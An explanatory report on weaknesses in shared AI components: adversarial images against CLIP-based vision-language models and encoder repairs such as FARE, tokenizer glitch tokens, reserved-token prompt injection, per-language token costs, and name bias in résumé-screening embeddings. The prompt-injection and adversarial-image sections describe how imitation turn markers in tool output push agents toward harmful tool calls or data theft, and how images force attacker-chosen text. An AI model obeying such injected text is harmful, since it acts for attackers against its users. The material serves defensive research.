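The pattern hurt the performance of every system, but the effect varied even among systems with the same encoder. On VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, BLIP-2's score fell by two-thirds, while MiniGPT-4's barely fell. The two have different language models and take images at different resolutions, and the researchers had to stretch the pattern to fit each, so the table doesn't show which difference protected MiniGPT-4. Products that share an encoder are exposed to the same attack, but how much harm it does also depends on the rest of the product.

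A second version of the attack steers systems towards text the attacker chooses. When the target was "A great white shark flying over a bridge", LLaVA described a night-time city view as a shark flying over a city. Outputs usually matched the target much less closely. On COCO, the systems' captions averaged between 11 and 18 out of 100 on BLEU-4, which measures shared wording with the target.

Using more encoders to make the pattern raised the average rate for classification from 48.4 per cent with one encoder to 69.2 with 16 and 75.6 with 64. The choice of photographs mattered less. Replacing ImageNet with COCO lowered the 16-encoder rate only to 65.4 per cent. Patterns made with encoders trained on satellite and aerial photographs resembled those photographs, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the weakness comes partly from the encoders' training data. The public release of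 many encoders gives integrators a wide choice but also lets attackers use more encoders to make these patterns.

Attacks don't transfer easily between all encoders. According to Zhang and colleagues, most earlier attacks assumed that the product used the same encoder as the attacker or a very similar one, and they worked poorly on different designs. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared which fifth of an image's patches mattered most to each model. The overlap between one common CLIP encoder and LLaVA was 0.112, where 1 would mean identical patches and two random choices would score about 0.11. Even a system built on a CLIP encoder may therefore rely on different parts of a picture than the encoder's own attention suggests. This hinders particular attack methods but doesn't provide lasting protection, because Zhang and colleagues then developed an attack that transferred better,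 including to commercial systems.

### Repairing the shared part

If the weakness is in the encoder, a component maker can try to remove it there. The usual method is adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed inputs. One version for CLIP, called TeCoA, trained the encoder to classify perturbed ImageNet photographs correctly. But TeCoA also changed the embeddings of ordinary images, so a connector trained on the old embeddings received inputs unlike those it was trained on.

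Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) to avoid this. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_orig, and train a new encoder φ to reduce the following loss:

loss = max ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖², over all z within the bound around x

For each photograph, the training procedure searches for the perturbed version within the bound whose new embedding is furthest from the clean photograph's original embedding. It then adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. The clean photograph is also within the bound, so keeping the largest distance small means ordinary images roughly keep their old embeddings. An integrator can therefore swap in the new encoder without retraining the connector or the language model. The training took about 0.2 per cent of the computing needed to train CLIP.

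Schlarmann and colleagues put two versions of FARE into LLaVA, one trained at 2/255 and the other at 4/255. The table shows average scores over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. The averages mix CIDEr scores with percentages of correct answers, so they are useful mainly for comparing encoders.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Ordinary images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
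| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The same replacement encoders also made OpenFlamingo more resistant to attack. With the 4/255 version, its average score under attack at 4/255 rose from 0.4 to 14.3, while its average score on ordinary images fell from 53.0 to 47.5.

FARE did best against attempts to make LLaVA output an exact text, such as advice to sell one's stocks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six texts on 25 photographs each. All 150 attempts succeeded at both bounds with the original encoder, and none succeeded with the 4/255 version of FARE. FARE also stopped attacks from transferring between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. It helped against images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests, too. At a very large bound of 64/255, LLaVA complied with 36 of 40 requests when it used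 the original encoder and 23 when it used FARE, although Schlarmann and colleagues warn that this test may overstate the protection.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between tasks. With the 4/255 version, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell from 37.1 to 27.6 per cent. The encoder's own accuracy at zero-shot classification fell from 73.1 to 61.1 per cent on average over 13 datasets, and from 62.6 to 18.3 per cent on satellite images. LLaVA also made more mistakes about whether an object was in a picture. If a maker replaced the encoder for everyone, products that may never face an attack would also lose accuracy.

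FARE protects only against the kind of image change used in its training. When Huang and colleagues tried their attack on the 2/255 version, the average success rate for classification was 13.4 per cent. It rose to 58.3 per cent when the perturbation was limited in overall size rather than at each colour value, and to 96.2 per cent when the attack used a visible patch on the image. FARE also leaves CLIP's text encoder unchanged, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) proposes a separate repair for that encoder.

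### Later repairs

Developers have since used the same approach outside chat assistants. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes an image encoder, repaired this time by training against visible patches, that can be put back into a robot-control model without retraining the rest. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applies FARE to the encoders of models that predict how an environment will change.

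In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues try to reduce the loss of accuracy by freezing all of CLIP's weights and making small changes only at the start of the network, including a filter that blurs fine detail. Across 16 classification datasets, they report accuracy gains over FARE of 10.8 per cent on ordinary images and 4.4 per cent under attack. Their method needed about 2,000 training images, compared with 1.28 million for FARE.

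Malik and colleagues argue that drop-in repairs can give only limited protection, because an encoder that must keep CLIP's old embeddings cannot shed enough of CLIP's weaknesses. In their tests on LLaVA, ordinary CLIP averaged 100.3 on two captioning datasets and 1.1 under their strongest attack, at 8/255. A version of FARE averaged 87.6 and 13.0. An encoder of the same size that other researchers had trained on perturbed images from the start, using a very large collection of captioned web images, averaged 96.1 and 41.6. It lost less accuracy than FARE and gave much more protection, but Malik and colleagues had to train the connector and adapt the language model to work with it.

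The better encoder also had far more adversarial training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compatibility. A smaller encoder that also didn't have to match CLIP's embeddings, but was adversarially trained only on ImageNet, averaged just 7.3 under the same attack. Scale and captions probably matter at least as much as not having to match CLIP's embeddings.

An integrator who keeps the original encoder has few good options. Malik and colleagues tried adversarial training on the connector and language model while leaving ordinary CLIP in place. The average caption score on ordinary images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strongest attack was zero. Adding random noise to each incoming image worked much better. It raised LLaVA's scores under attack to about the level of systems with robust encoders, with little loss on ordinary images. The noise still helped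 when the attacker planned for random noise in general, but not when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence.

### Weaknesses that repaired encoders share

A repair that works for one product may still leave many products open to the same attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested this with four versions of LLaVA that shared a connector and language model and differed only in the image encoder. One used ordinary CLIP, and the others used FARE, TeCoA and Sim-CLIP. Sim-CLIP is a repair that, like FARE, keeps embeddings close to the original. For 500 questions about images that all four versions answered correctly, the researchers perturbed each image within 4/255 to fool one version, then showed it to the others without further adjustment.

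The table gives the percentage of questions that each version then got wrong. Rows show the encoder used to make the attack, and columns show the encoder in the attacked system.

| Attack made on | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | Sim-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2.2 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 2.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

Only three of 1,500 attacks made on ordinary CLIP worked on the robust encoders. Attacks made on one robust encoder worked on another in 6.0 to 11.8 per cent of cases, but success rates were also low on the encoder each attack was made for. The attack made on FARE fooled the Sim-CLIP version 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.8 per cent for the attack made on Sim-CLIP itself, so an attacker would lose very little by using the wrong one of these two encoders. Attacks were about half as effective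 when transferred between TeCoA and either of the others. FARE and Sim-CLIP, which are more similar repairs, therefore also had more similar weaknesses.

Coming from the same CLIP model does not explain this by itself, because ordinary CLIP belongs to the same family and shares little with the repaired versions. The repaired versions were also all trained on ImageNet, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the images from that of the training goal. Wang and colleagues favour the training goal as the explanation. They found that robust models respond to changes in similar, meaningful regions of an image, while ordinary models respond to scattered pixels that differ from model to model.

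Results from Nie and colleagues suggest a more specific mechanism. They replaced parts of ordinary CLIP with the matching parts of FARE, starting from the input. Replacing the first layer alone raised accuracy under attack on one dataset from 0 to 55.0 per cent, and also replacing the first attention module raised it to 80.7 per cent, close to the maximum. TeCoA's protection also came mostly from these early layers. If FARE and TeCoA both filter out the same fine detail, a perturbation that gets past one has a good chance of getting past the other. Neither research group has tested this link directly.

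With a larger bound of 16/255, transfer among the robust encoders rose to between 23.8 and 34.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues treat this as weaker evidence, since large changes may damage the picture. But equally large perturbations made using ordinary CLIP fooled the robust encoders less than 1 per cent of the time, so damage to the picture alone cannot explain the result.

Wang and colleagues also report a much higher average success rate, 80.4 per cent, from a separate experiment that did not involve CLIP or LLaVA. It tested purifiers, programs that try to clean an image before a model sees it. The researchers put each of eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary image classifier and made an attack using a ninth. The 80.4 per cent average includes the classifier with no purifier. Without that case, the average is about 79.5 per cent, with a range from 58.0 to 96.2. The experiment supports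 the general idea that similar defences can fail together, but it does not measure how often attacks pass between robust encoders.

The encoder results suggest that giving all products built on CLIP the same repair removes one shared weakness but can leave them with another. If every such product switched to FARE, images made to fool ordinary CLIP would mostly stop working. Attackers could then use FARE, which is also public, to make new ones. By the figures in the table, those would succeed about 14 per cent of the time, down from 35 per cent before the switch, but the remaining failures would still occur in many products at once. An integrator who privately trained a robust encoder by a similar method might gain little from keeping it secret, since attackers could develop their images on FARE.

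Wang and colleagues therefore want developers to aim for defences that are individually strong and have different weaknesses. Some current work combines defences instead. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, train a FARE-style encoder and a TeCoA-style encoder from the same CLIP weights, make the two more similar during training, and then merge them. The merged encoder outperforms either method alone. But if it became the standard replacement, a successful attack on it could affect products that would otherwise have used two different defences.

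## Faults in shared tokenizers

A fault in a tokenizer tends to last as long as the models trained with it, because tokenizers are much harder to replace than some other components. For example, an integrator can swap CLIP's image encoder for a repaired one such as FARE and keep the rest of the product. One tokenizer also often serves many models. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) lists one OpenAI tokenizer used by GPT-4o, the GPT-5 family and the open gpt-oss models, and one Anthropic tokenizer used by Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1.

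An attacker can alter a tokenizer's vocabulary, but tokenizers also have accidental faults. Some tokens cause erratic output because they rarely appeared in the model's training data. If an outsider's text contains reserved tokens, the model can treat it as a genuine instruction. Most tokenizers also need far more tokens for some languages than for others, which makes those languages more expensive to use.

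### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) describes how BPE builds a vocabulary. The algorithm starts from single bytes, which in English text are single letters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

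Suppose the sample contains "seat" four times, "sea" three times and "tea" twice. The letters "e" and "a" are adjacent in all nine words, so the first merge creates "ea". The most common pair is now "s" and "ea", which occurs seven times, so the second merge creates "sea". Next, "sea" and "t" occur together four times, while "t" and "ea" occur together only twice, so the third merge creates "seat". If the algorithm stops there, the vocabulary has seven tokens: the four letters, "ea", "sea" and "seat".

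The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text. The word "seat" becomes one token, "tea" becomes two ("t" and "ea"), and "east" becomes three ("ea", "s" and "t").

During training, a language model learns an embedding for each token's number. If "seat" is number 7 and an integrator switches to a tokenizer in which 7 means "tea", the model will treat every "tea" as "seat". Serval notes that a model needs at least new embeddings to use a different tokenizer, and that retraining them takes computing time and may reduce quality.

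### Undertrained tokens

Developers often build the tokenizer from a different sample of text than they use to train the model. A string may be common enough in the tokenizer's sample to get its own token but rare or absent in the model's training text. The model then has little or no chance to learn a useful embedding for that token, and its output can become erratic when the token appears.

The best-known case is from early 2023, when Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some of OpenAI's GPT-3 models could not repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. One model answered "distribute" instead. The usual explanation is that the text used to build the tokenizer contained many of that user's posts, while the model's training text contained few or none. In 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo automated the search for such tokens. Their tool looks for tokens whose embeddings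 resemble those of known unused tokens, then prompts the model to repeat them.

Newer models still have faulty tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) found a well-known faulty Chinese token in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B by analysing the weights, without running the model.

Chizhov and colleagues traced the sources of undertrained tokens in models that write code. They built a tokenizer from about 36,000 code files and recorded how many repositories (separate software projects) contained each merged pair. Some tokens among the first 5,000 merges came from a single project, including several versions of the name of one PHP project. Others were leftovers from the merging process, such as "verride", which the algorithm needs to build "override" but which hardly ever appears alone. StarCoder2, an open code model, has a token for a long variable name that contains a misspelt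 "Lorem ipsum", the standard placeholder text.

The researchers then changed the rule for choosing the next merge. Ordinary BPE ranks pairs by their frequency F. The most successful new rule ranks them by:

priority = F × log R × L

Here R is the number of repositories that contain the pair and L is the number of programming languages. A pair found in only one repository scores zero, because log 1 is 0. Chizhov and colleagues trained a small language model with each tokenizer and tested its 646 most suspicious tokens. They found 640 undertrained tokens with ordinary BPE and 44 with the new rule. The new tokenizer also compressed code slightly better. But a maker has to choose the rule before training the model, and nobody has tested this one on large models or on ordinary prose.

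In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a repair for existing models. They asked each of ten models to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters, and called a token a glitch token if the model failed any of these tests. About 12 to 20 per cent of each vocabulary were glitch tokens. This category is much broader than undertrained tokens, since a model may understand a word well and still miscount its letters. For between 15 and 29 per cent of the glitch tokens, the model failed only the counting test.

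One glitch token is "fortawesome". When a question contained it, a model described a game about building forts, but the model correctly described a library of icons when the question used "fort awesome", with a space.

Deleting the merge that creates a faulty token leaves the string in smaller pieces, but it can also break normal tokens. When Tang and colleagues tried this repair on two models, it fixed 37 and 41 per cent of the glitch tokens but broke 10 and 6 per cent of the normal ones, and both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. In one model, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token but also a step towards the normal token "Infrastructure". Deleting its merge splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails the tests on that word.

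For each glitch token, GlitchPatch searches in advance for sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same text, tests the best candidates on the model, and saves the one that works best in a table. When the glitch token appears in a user's text, GlitchPatch substitutes the saved sequence. It doesn't change the merges, the model's weights, or the handling of normal tokens.

This fixed 85.1 per cent of glitch tokens on average and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.9 to 2.3 per cent. The best earlier method, which has to add trained parts to the model, fixed 70.7 per cent. Tang and colleagues also tested five models on practical tasks, such as copying text and completing names in code, with glitch tokens in the input. Average accuracy rose from 45.2 to 67.8 per cent.

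An integrator can apply this repair without the component maker's help, as long as it runs the model itself. It must rebuild the table after any fine-tuning, which would take up to about two hours on eight A100 processors for the models in the study.

An integrator can't assume that a list of faulty tokens from one model will be right for another that shares its tokenizer. Tang and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 that share a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and found 22,026 glitch tokens in the smaller model and 15,878 in the larger one. The larger model may have fewer simply because it is better at spelling and counting, but the two lists still differ.

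### Reserved tokens in untrusted text

The reserved tokens that mark turns in a conversation can also be written as short strings of ordinary characters, which anyone can type into a web page or a résumé. When a product receives one of these strings, its software can encode it as either the reserved token or several ordinary tokens. The text looks the same in the product's logs either way.

The choice matters for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will process. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured its effect on four open models. In their simulated tasks, a tool such as a search function returned text containing a hidden instruction and imitation turn markers. An attack succeeded if the model then called the tool the attacker wanted. They tested each model on 400 cases in which the attacker wanted a harmful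 action and 400 in which the attacker wanted to steal data.

Encoding a marker as ordinary tokens also lengthens the input, which might itself affect the model. Zhan and colleagues therefore added the same number of tokens to the reserved version by splitting ordinary words elsewhere in the text. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Harmful action, reserved tokens | Harmful action, ordinary tokens | Data theft, reserved tokens | Data theft, ordinary tokens |
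|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8 | 39.7 | 99.2 | 49.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 92.7 | 27.2 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 26.2 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 75.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 |

Ordinary encoding cut the success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of the four models. On Qwen3-8B, the difference was only 8 points for harmful actions and almost zero for data theft. That model apparently recognises the imitation markers from their text by reasoning about them before it acts. When the researchers turned its reasoning off, the difference for harmful actions grew to 50 points.

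An earlier study found no effect on Qwen3-8B, but it measured the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool in cases where that probability was already almost 100 per cent. Zhan and colleagues reproduced the result with the same measure and argue that the measure could not show a decrease in those cases.

Reserved tokens seem to get their authority from the component maker's training. In three pairs of models, the version the maker had fine-tuned to follow instructions responded more strongly to reserved tokens than its base model did. Zhan and colleagues suggest that this training uses reserved tokens only at real turn boundaries, so the model learns that a new instruction may follow them.

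Ordinary encoding also helped in AgentDojo, a test in which models carry out multi-step tasks and an attack counts only if it achieves its goal. It lowered the attack success rate by 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on the larger Qwen3-32B, but determined attackers can get around it. When the researchers searched for other ways to write the markers, the best ones came within 2 to 12 points of the success rate without any defence. Ordinary encoding takes little effort and protects against standard attacks, but an integrator shouldn't rely on it alone.

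### Who controls the encoding

The usual way to get ordinary encoding is an option in Hugging Face's tokenizer library, but it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration file declares "special". Many model makers don't declare their tool-protocol tokens, which mark where a tool's output begins and ends, so the option skips them without warning.

Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that met their technical requirements. These models shared 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models (64 per cent), the option missed at least one tool-protocol token that an attacker could imitate. The count includes tokens that mark the start and end of a model's reasoning, so it covers slightly more than tool output. Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss were not affected.

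The researchers also tested attacks that used only these uncovered tokens. These attacks were weaker than those with imitation turn markers, but they still succeeded 9 to 20 percentage points more often with reserved encoding than with ordinary encoding.

Several organisations control parts of this arrangement:

| Setting | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Which reserved tokens exist and how strongly the model responds to them | The model's maker |
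| Which tokens the configuration file declares special | The model's maker |
| Which tokens the protective option covers | The maintainers of the tokenizer library |
| Whether marker text in a tool's output becomes a reserved token by default | The developers of the serving software |
| Whether to turn on the option, and which text to treat as untrusted | The integrator that runs the model |

vLLM, a common program for running language models, encodes such marker text as reserved tokens by default. An integrator that uses vLLM and changes nothing is therefore exposed. One that turns on the library's option may believe it has solved the problem, even though the model's maker left some tokens undeclared.

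Integrators can close this gap without retraining. Zhan and colleagues encode the trusted and untrusted parts of the input separately, and for the untrusted part they use a copy of the tokenizer that can't produce reserved tokens. This changed nothing in the 545 harmless tool outputs they checked. The method requires the integrator to control the tokenizer and to know which parts of the input came from outsiders. Customers of hosted models usually don't control the tokenizer and depend on the provider's handling, which the study did not test.

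### Unequal cost across languages

BPE gives single tokens to strings that are common in its sample. If the sample is mostly English, English words tend to become one or two tokens each, while words in other languages break into many small pieces. Providers usually charge by the token and also measure the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, in tokens.

Suppose a sentence takes 10 tokens in one language and its translation takes 30 in another. At $2.50 per million input tokens, which was GPT-4o's price in May 2026, a million such sentences cost $25 in the first language and $75 in the second. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds 12,800 of the sentences in the first language but only about 4,270 in the second. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, express the loss of space as:

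effective context = context window / token ratio

With a ratio of 3, the 128,000-token window holds only as much content as about 42,700 tokens would in the first language. An answer with the same content also takes about three times as long to generate, if the model produces tokens at a constant speed.

The table shows how many tokens each language needed for every token of English. Serval measured these ratios by running professional translations of the same English news articles through current tokenizers.

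| Language | OpenAI (o200k) | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V3/V4 | Gemma 3 | Mistral (Tekken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

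No tokenizer is best for every language. Mistral's has the lowest token counts relative to English for French and Arabic, and the highest for Chinese and Khmer. Hindi text takes 34 per cent more tokens than the same text in English with Gemma 3, and 356 per cent more with Qwen3.

Pricing rules can widen the cost gap between languages. Google charges twice as much per input token for Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated a long conversation in which the software resends the whole history at every turn. With French using 1.41 times as many tokens as English, the French version reached the higher price at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. Between those points, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

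Roy and colleagues compared token counts for 120 short pieces of programming help in English and in translation. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 4.50 times as many with Qwen2.5's. The translations kept error names and code in English, which probably lowered the ratios. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yoruba had a higher ratio than Bengali, at 2.37, even though Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet. That figure is less certain because the Yoruba texts were machine-translated and had only a basic check.

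Other studies count tokens per word. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports averages of 1.23 for English, 2.66 for Ukrainian and about 3.1 for Greek and Maltese. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) covers 19 African languages and divides each language's tokens per word by the English figure. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median ratio was 1.88 and the highest was 8.92, for text in the N'Ko script of West Africa. Amharic's ratio was 7.36 with GPT-5's tokenizer but 2.47 with Gemma 4's.

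Somide treats these ratios as differences in cost for the same content, but that is accurate only if both languages use the same number of words to express it. A language that uses fewer, longer words to say the same thing will look more expensive than it is. Serval's ratios are a better guide to bills because they compare whole texts.

It is less clear whether a high token count also makes a model's answers worse. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy tended to be lower in African languages with more tokens per word, but notes that the amount and quality of training data could explain this. Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between the token ratio and GPT-4o's accuracy across 15 African languages. The model's accuracy was 59 per cent in Amharic, which had by far the highest ratio, but only 37 per cent in Wolof, which had a low ratio.

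Component makers can reduce the inequality when they build a new tokenizer. Meta enlarged its vocabulary from 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 to about 200,000 in Llama 4 and trained on much more multilingual text. According to Somide, the average ratio for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share a script, fell from 9.26 to 3.24. A tokenizer designed for a particular group of languages can do better still. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Indian languages that needs 1.65 tokens per word of Odia, while Llama 4's needs 10.51 and GPT-OSS's needs 6.26.

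Such specialisation makes a tokenizer less efficient on other languages when the vocabulary stays the same size. Serval built a tokenizer for French and English with the same vocabulary size as Mistral's. It used 11.5 per cent fewer tokens than Mistral's on French, but 30 per cent more on Spanish, 38 per cent more on German and about twice as many on Chinese.

Integrators have fewer options. Serval tried adding 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, but this lowered the French ratio only from 1.56 to 1.43. A model would also need training to use the new tokens. For most integrators, the practical remedy is to choose a different model, but the advertised price per token is a poor basis for that choice. The tokenizer of the newest Claude models turned Serval's English articles into about 84,000 tokens, while the others produced between 52,000 and 54,000. Serval therefore recommends comparing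 what each provider charges for the same document.

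## Embedding models in résumé screening

Hiring tools often rank applicants with an embedding model that someone else trained. The ranking is a zero-shot search, like those developers build with CLIP, but with a job description as the query and résumés as the results. Anything that shifts a résumé's embedding, including the applicant's name, can change who reaches a recruiter. If many employers use the same model, they may all reject the same people.

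### From job description to shortlist

Like the hiring tool in the opening section, the software ranks résumés by the cosine similarity between each résumé's embedding and the job description's, then passes those that score above a cut-off to a recruiter.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the job description's embedding is (3, 4) and the recruiter will read two of these four résumés:

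| Candidate | Embedding | Similarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (20, 21) | 0.993 | 1 |
| B | (8, 15) | 0.988 | 2 |
| C | (10, 9) | 0.981 | 3 |
| D | (12, 5) | 0.862 | 4 |

For B, the similarity is (3 × 8 + 4 × 15) / (5 × 17), or 84/85 (about 0.988), where 5 and 17 are the lengths of the two embeddings. Suppose changing only the first name on B's résumé moves its embedding to (7, 15). The similarity falls to 0.979, C takes second place, and the recruiter never sees B's résumé.

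B's score changed by only about 0.01, but real scores can be close enough for that to matter. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) compared real résumés with job descriptions. Résumés from the right occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than those from other occupations.

### An experiment with names

Wilson and Caliskan used 554 public résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, designers and secondary school teachers. They ranked the résumés with three embedding models: E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. All three descend from one base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, although the University of Washington (2024) announced the study as a test of models from three different companies. Developers fine-tuned the base model to make E5 and GritLM, and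 Salesforce fine-tuned E5 to make SFR.

The researchers put a name at the top of each résumé. They chose 120 first names, with 20 for each of four groups (Black women, Black men, White women and White men) and 40 more White names for a later check. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. Every résumé appeared with names from every group, so the groups had identical qualifications.

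For each job description, the researchers selected the top 10 per cent of résumés. They used a chi-square test to check whether the groups' shares differed by more than chance. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison. The table shows the percentage of tests with each result.

| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
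| White and Black names | 85.1 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Male and female names | 51.9 | 11.1 | 37.0 |
| White male and White female | 18.5 | 25.9 | 55.6 |
| White female and Black female | 48.1 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| Black female and Black male | 66.7 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
| White male and Black male | 100 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are shares of tests, so the 85.1 per cent does not mean that White names took 85.1 per cent of the places. A test counts the same whether the gap is large or barely significant. The 8.6 and 6.3 per cent do not correspond to whole numbers of tests out of 27. They roughly fit 7 and 5 tests out of 81, so Wilson and Caliskan may have pooled results from three cut-offs for that comparison.

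Black men did worst, and the pattern could not be predicted by adding the effect of race to the effect of gender. There was usually no significant difference between White men and White women, while Black women did better than Black men in two-thirds of the tests. The preferences did not follow occupational stereotypes either. Female names did better than male names in some tests for engineers, an occupation in which about 15 per cent of American workers are women.

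The three models had different biases even though all were built on Mistral-7B. Every preference for Black names in the main race comparison came from E5, and every preference for female names in the main gender comparison came from GritLM. The researchers did not test Mistral-7B itself or any unrelated embedding model, so the experiment cannot show how much of the bias came from the base model and how much from later training.

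### Common and uncommon names

The main result depends heavily on which White names the researchers used. They first chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When they switched to White names that were as common as the Black names, the result reversed, with Black names preferred in 51.9 per cent of tests and White names in 22.2 per cent.

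The main experiment is closer to what a real pool of American applicants would face, but the models may have favoured names for being common more than for being White. The applicant is rejected either way, but the distinction matters for repairing the model, because a method that removed racial associations from the embeddings could leave the preference for common names in place. Models may also associate some names with religion as well as race, such as Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad in the list of Black male names.

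Cutting each résumé to a name and a job title raised the share of tests with a significant gender difference from 63 to 85.2 per cent, and the whole increase came from tests that favoured women.

Removing names, pronouns and titles from résumés may not solve the problem, because other words can still reveal gender, according to *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026). Wilson and Caliskan cite earlier research that found words such as "cared" and "volunteered" more often in women's résumés, and "repaired" and "competed" more often in men's.

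### Newer embedding models

The closest follow-up is *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested four commercial embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. The test used 1,700 résumés and 154 job postings, with 100 first names per group. All four models selected groups unevenly for some jobs, but they did not favour the same group. White women were the most selected group in 48 per cent of cases with Cohere's model and 5 per cent with Mistral's, where White men were the most selected in 73 per cent.

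The researchers also checked whether a résumé stayed in the top five when they changed the name on it. On average, nearly half dropped out. However, replacing a name with another from the same group had about as much effect as replacing it with one from a different group. Replacing line breaks with spaces also made Mistral's model drop 73 per cent of its top five.

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that general instability explains some of the apparent unfairness, but not all of it. With Mistral's model, 63 per cent of the top five dropped out when a male name became female, compared with 28 per cent when a female name became male. A model that reacted randomly to new names should not show such a large difference between the two directions. The effect of individual names is also a reason for caution about the earlier study. It used the same 20 names per group on every résumé, so a few names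 that a model happened to score high or low could have skewed a group's result.

*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) isolates the instability in a different kind of search model, which compares texts token by token. All the candidates in a pool shared one name, and the researchers then replaced it with another for all of them, so no candidate could gain an advantage over the others from having a favoured name. The top candidate still changed in 17 per cent of trials with 10 candidates and 45.5 per cent of those with 50.

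Most of these tests are in English, where few words show a person's gender. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) compared gendered word forms in five languages. Rankings shifted more in French, Spanish and German than in English and Dutch. An integrator that tests a component only in English may therefore miss a fault that affects its other markets.

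An integrator's own fine-tuning can change the bias, but the change is hard to measure. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, compared an E5 model with fine-tuned versions by measuring how similar men's and women's biographies were within each occupation. Training the model to separate relevant from irrelevant documents barely changed the average similarity, from 0.776 to 0.764. Distillation lowered it to 0.599, which looks like a large increase in bias, but the difference shrank or reversed when Yadav adjusted for the overall arrangement of the embeddings. A separate test of stereotypes suggested more bias after distillation, but only in some categories.

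Yadav also describes a statistical error that other audits could easily repeat. An early version of the analysis treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent observations, although each biography appeared in thousands of pairs. That version gave a p-value near zero for a difference of only 0.0046.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, reported milder results in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They used a fine-tuned embedding model to rank artificial résumés for five jobs, adding signals of gender, age, disability, language or place of residence. The changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the researchers' tolerances for every signal. Measures of rank stability and ranking quality gave a few borderline results, including one for résumés with no added signal. The audit did not cover race.

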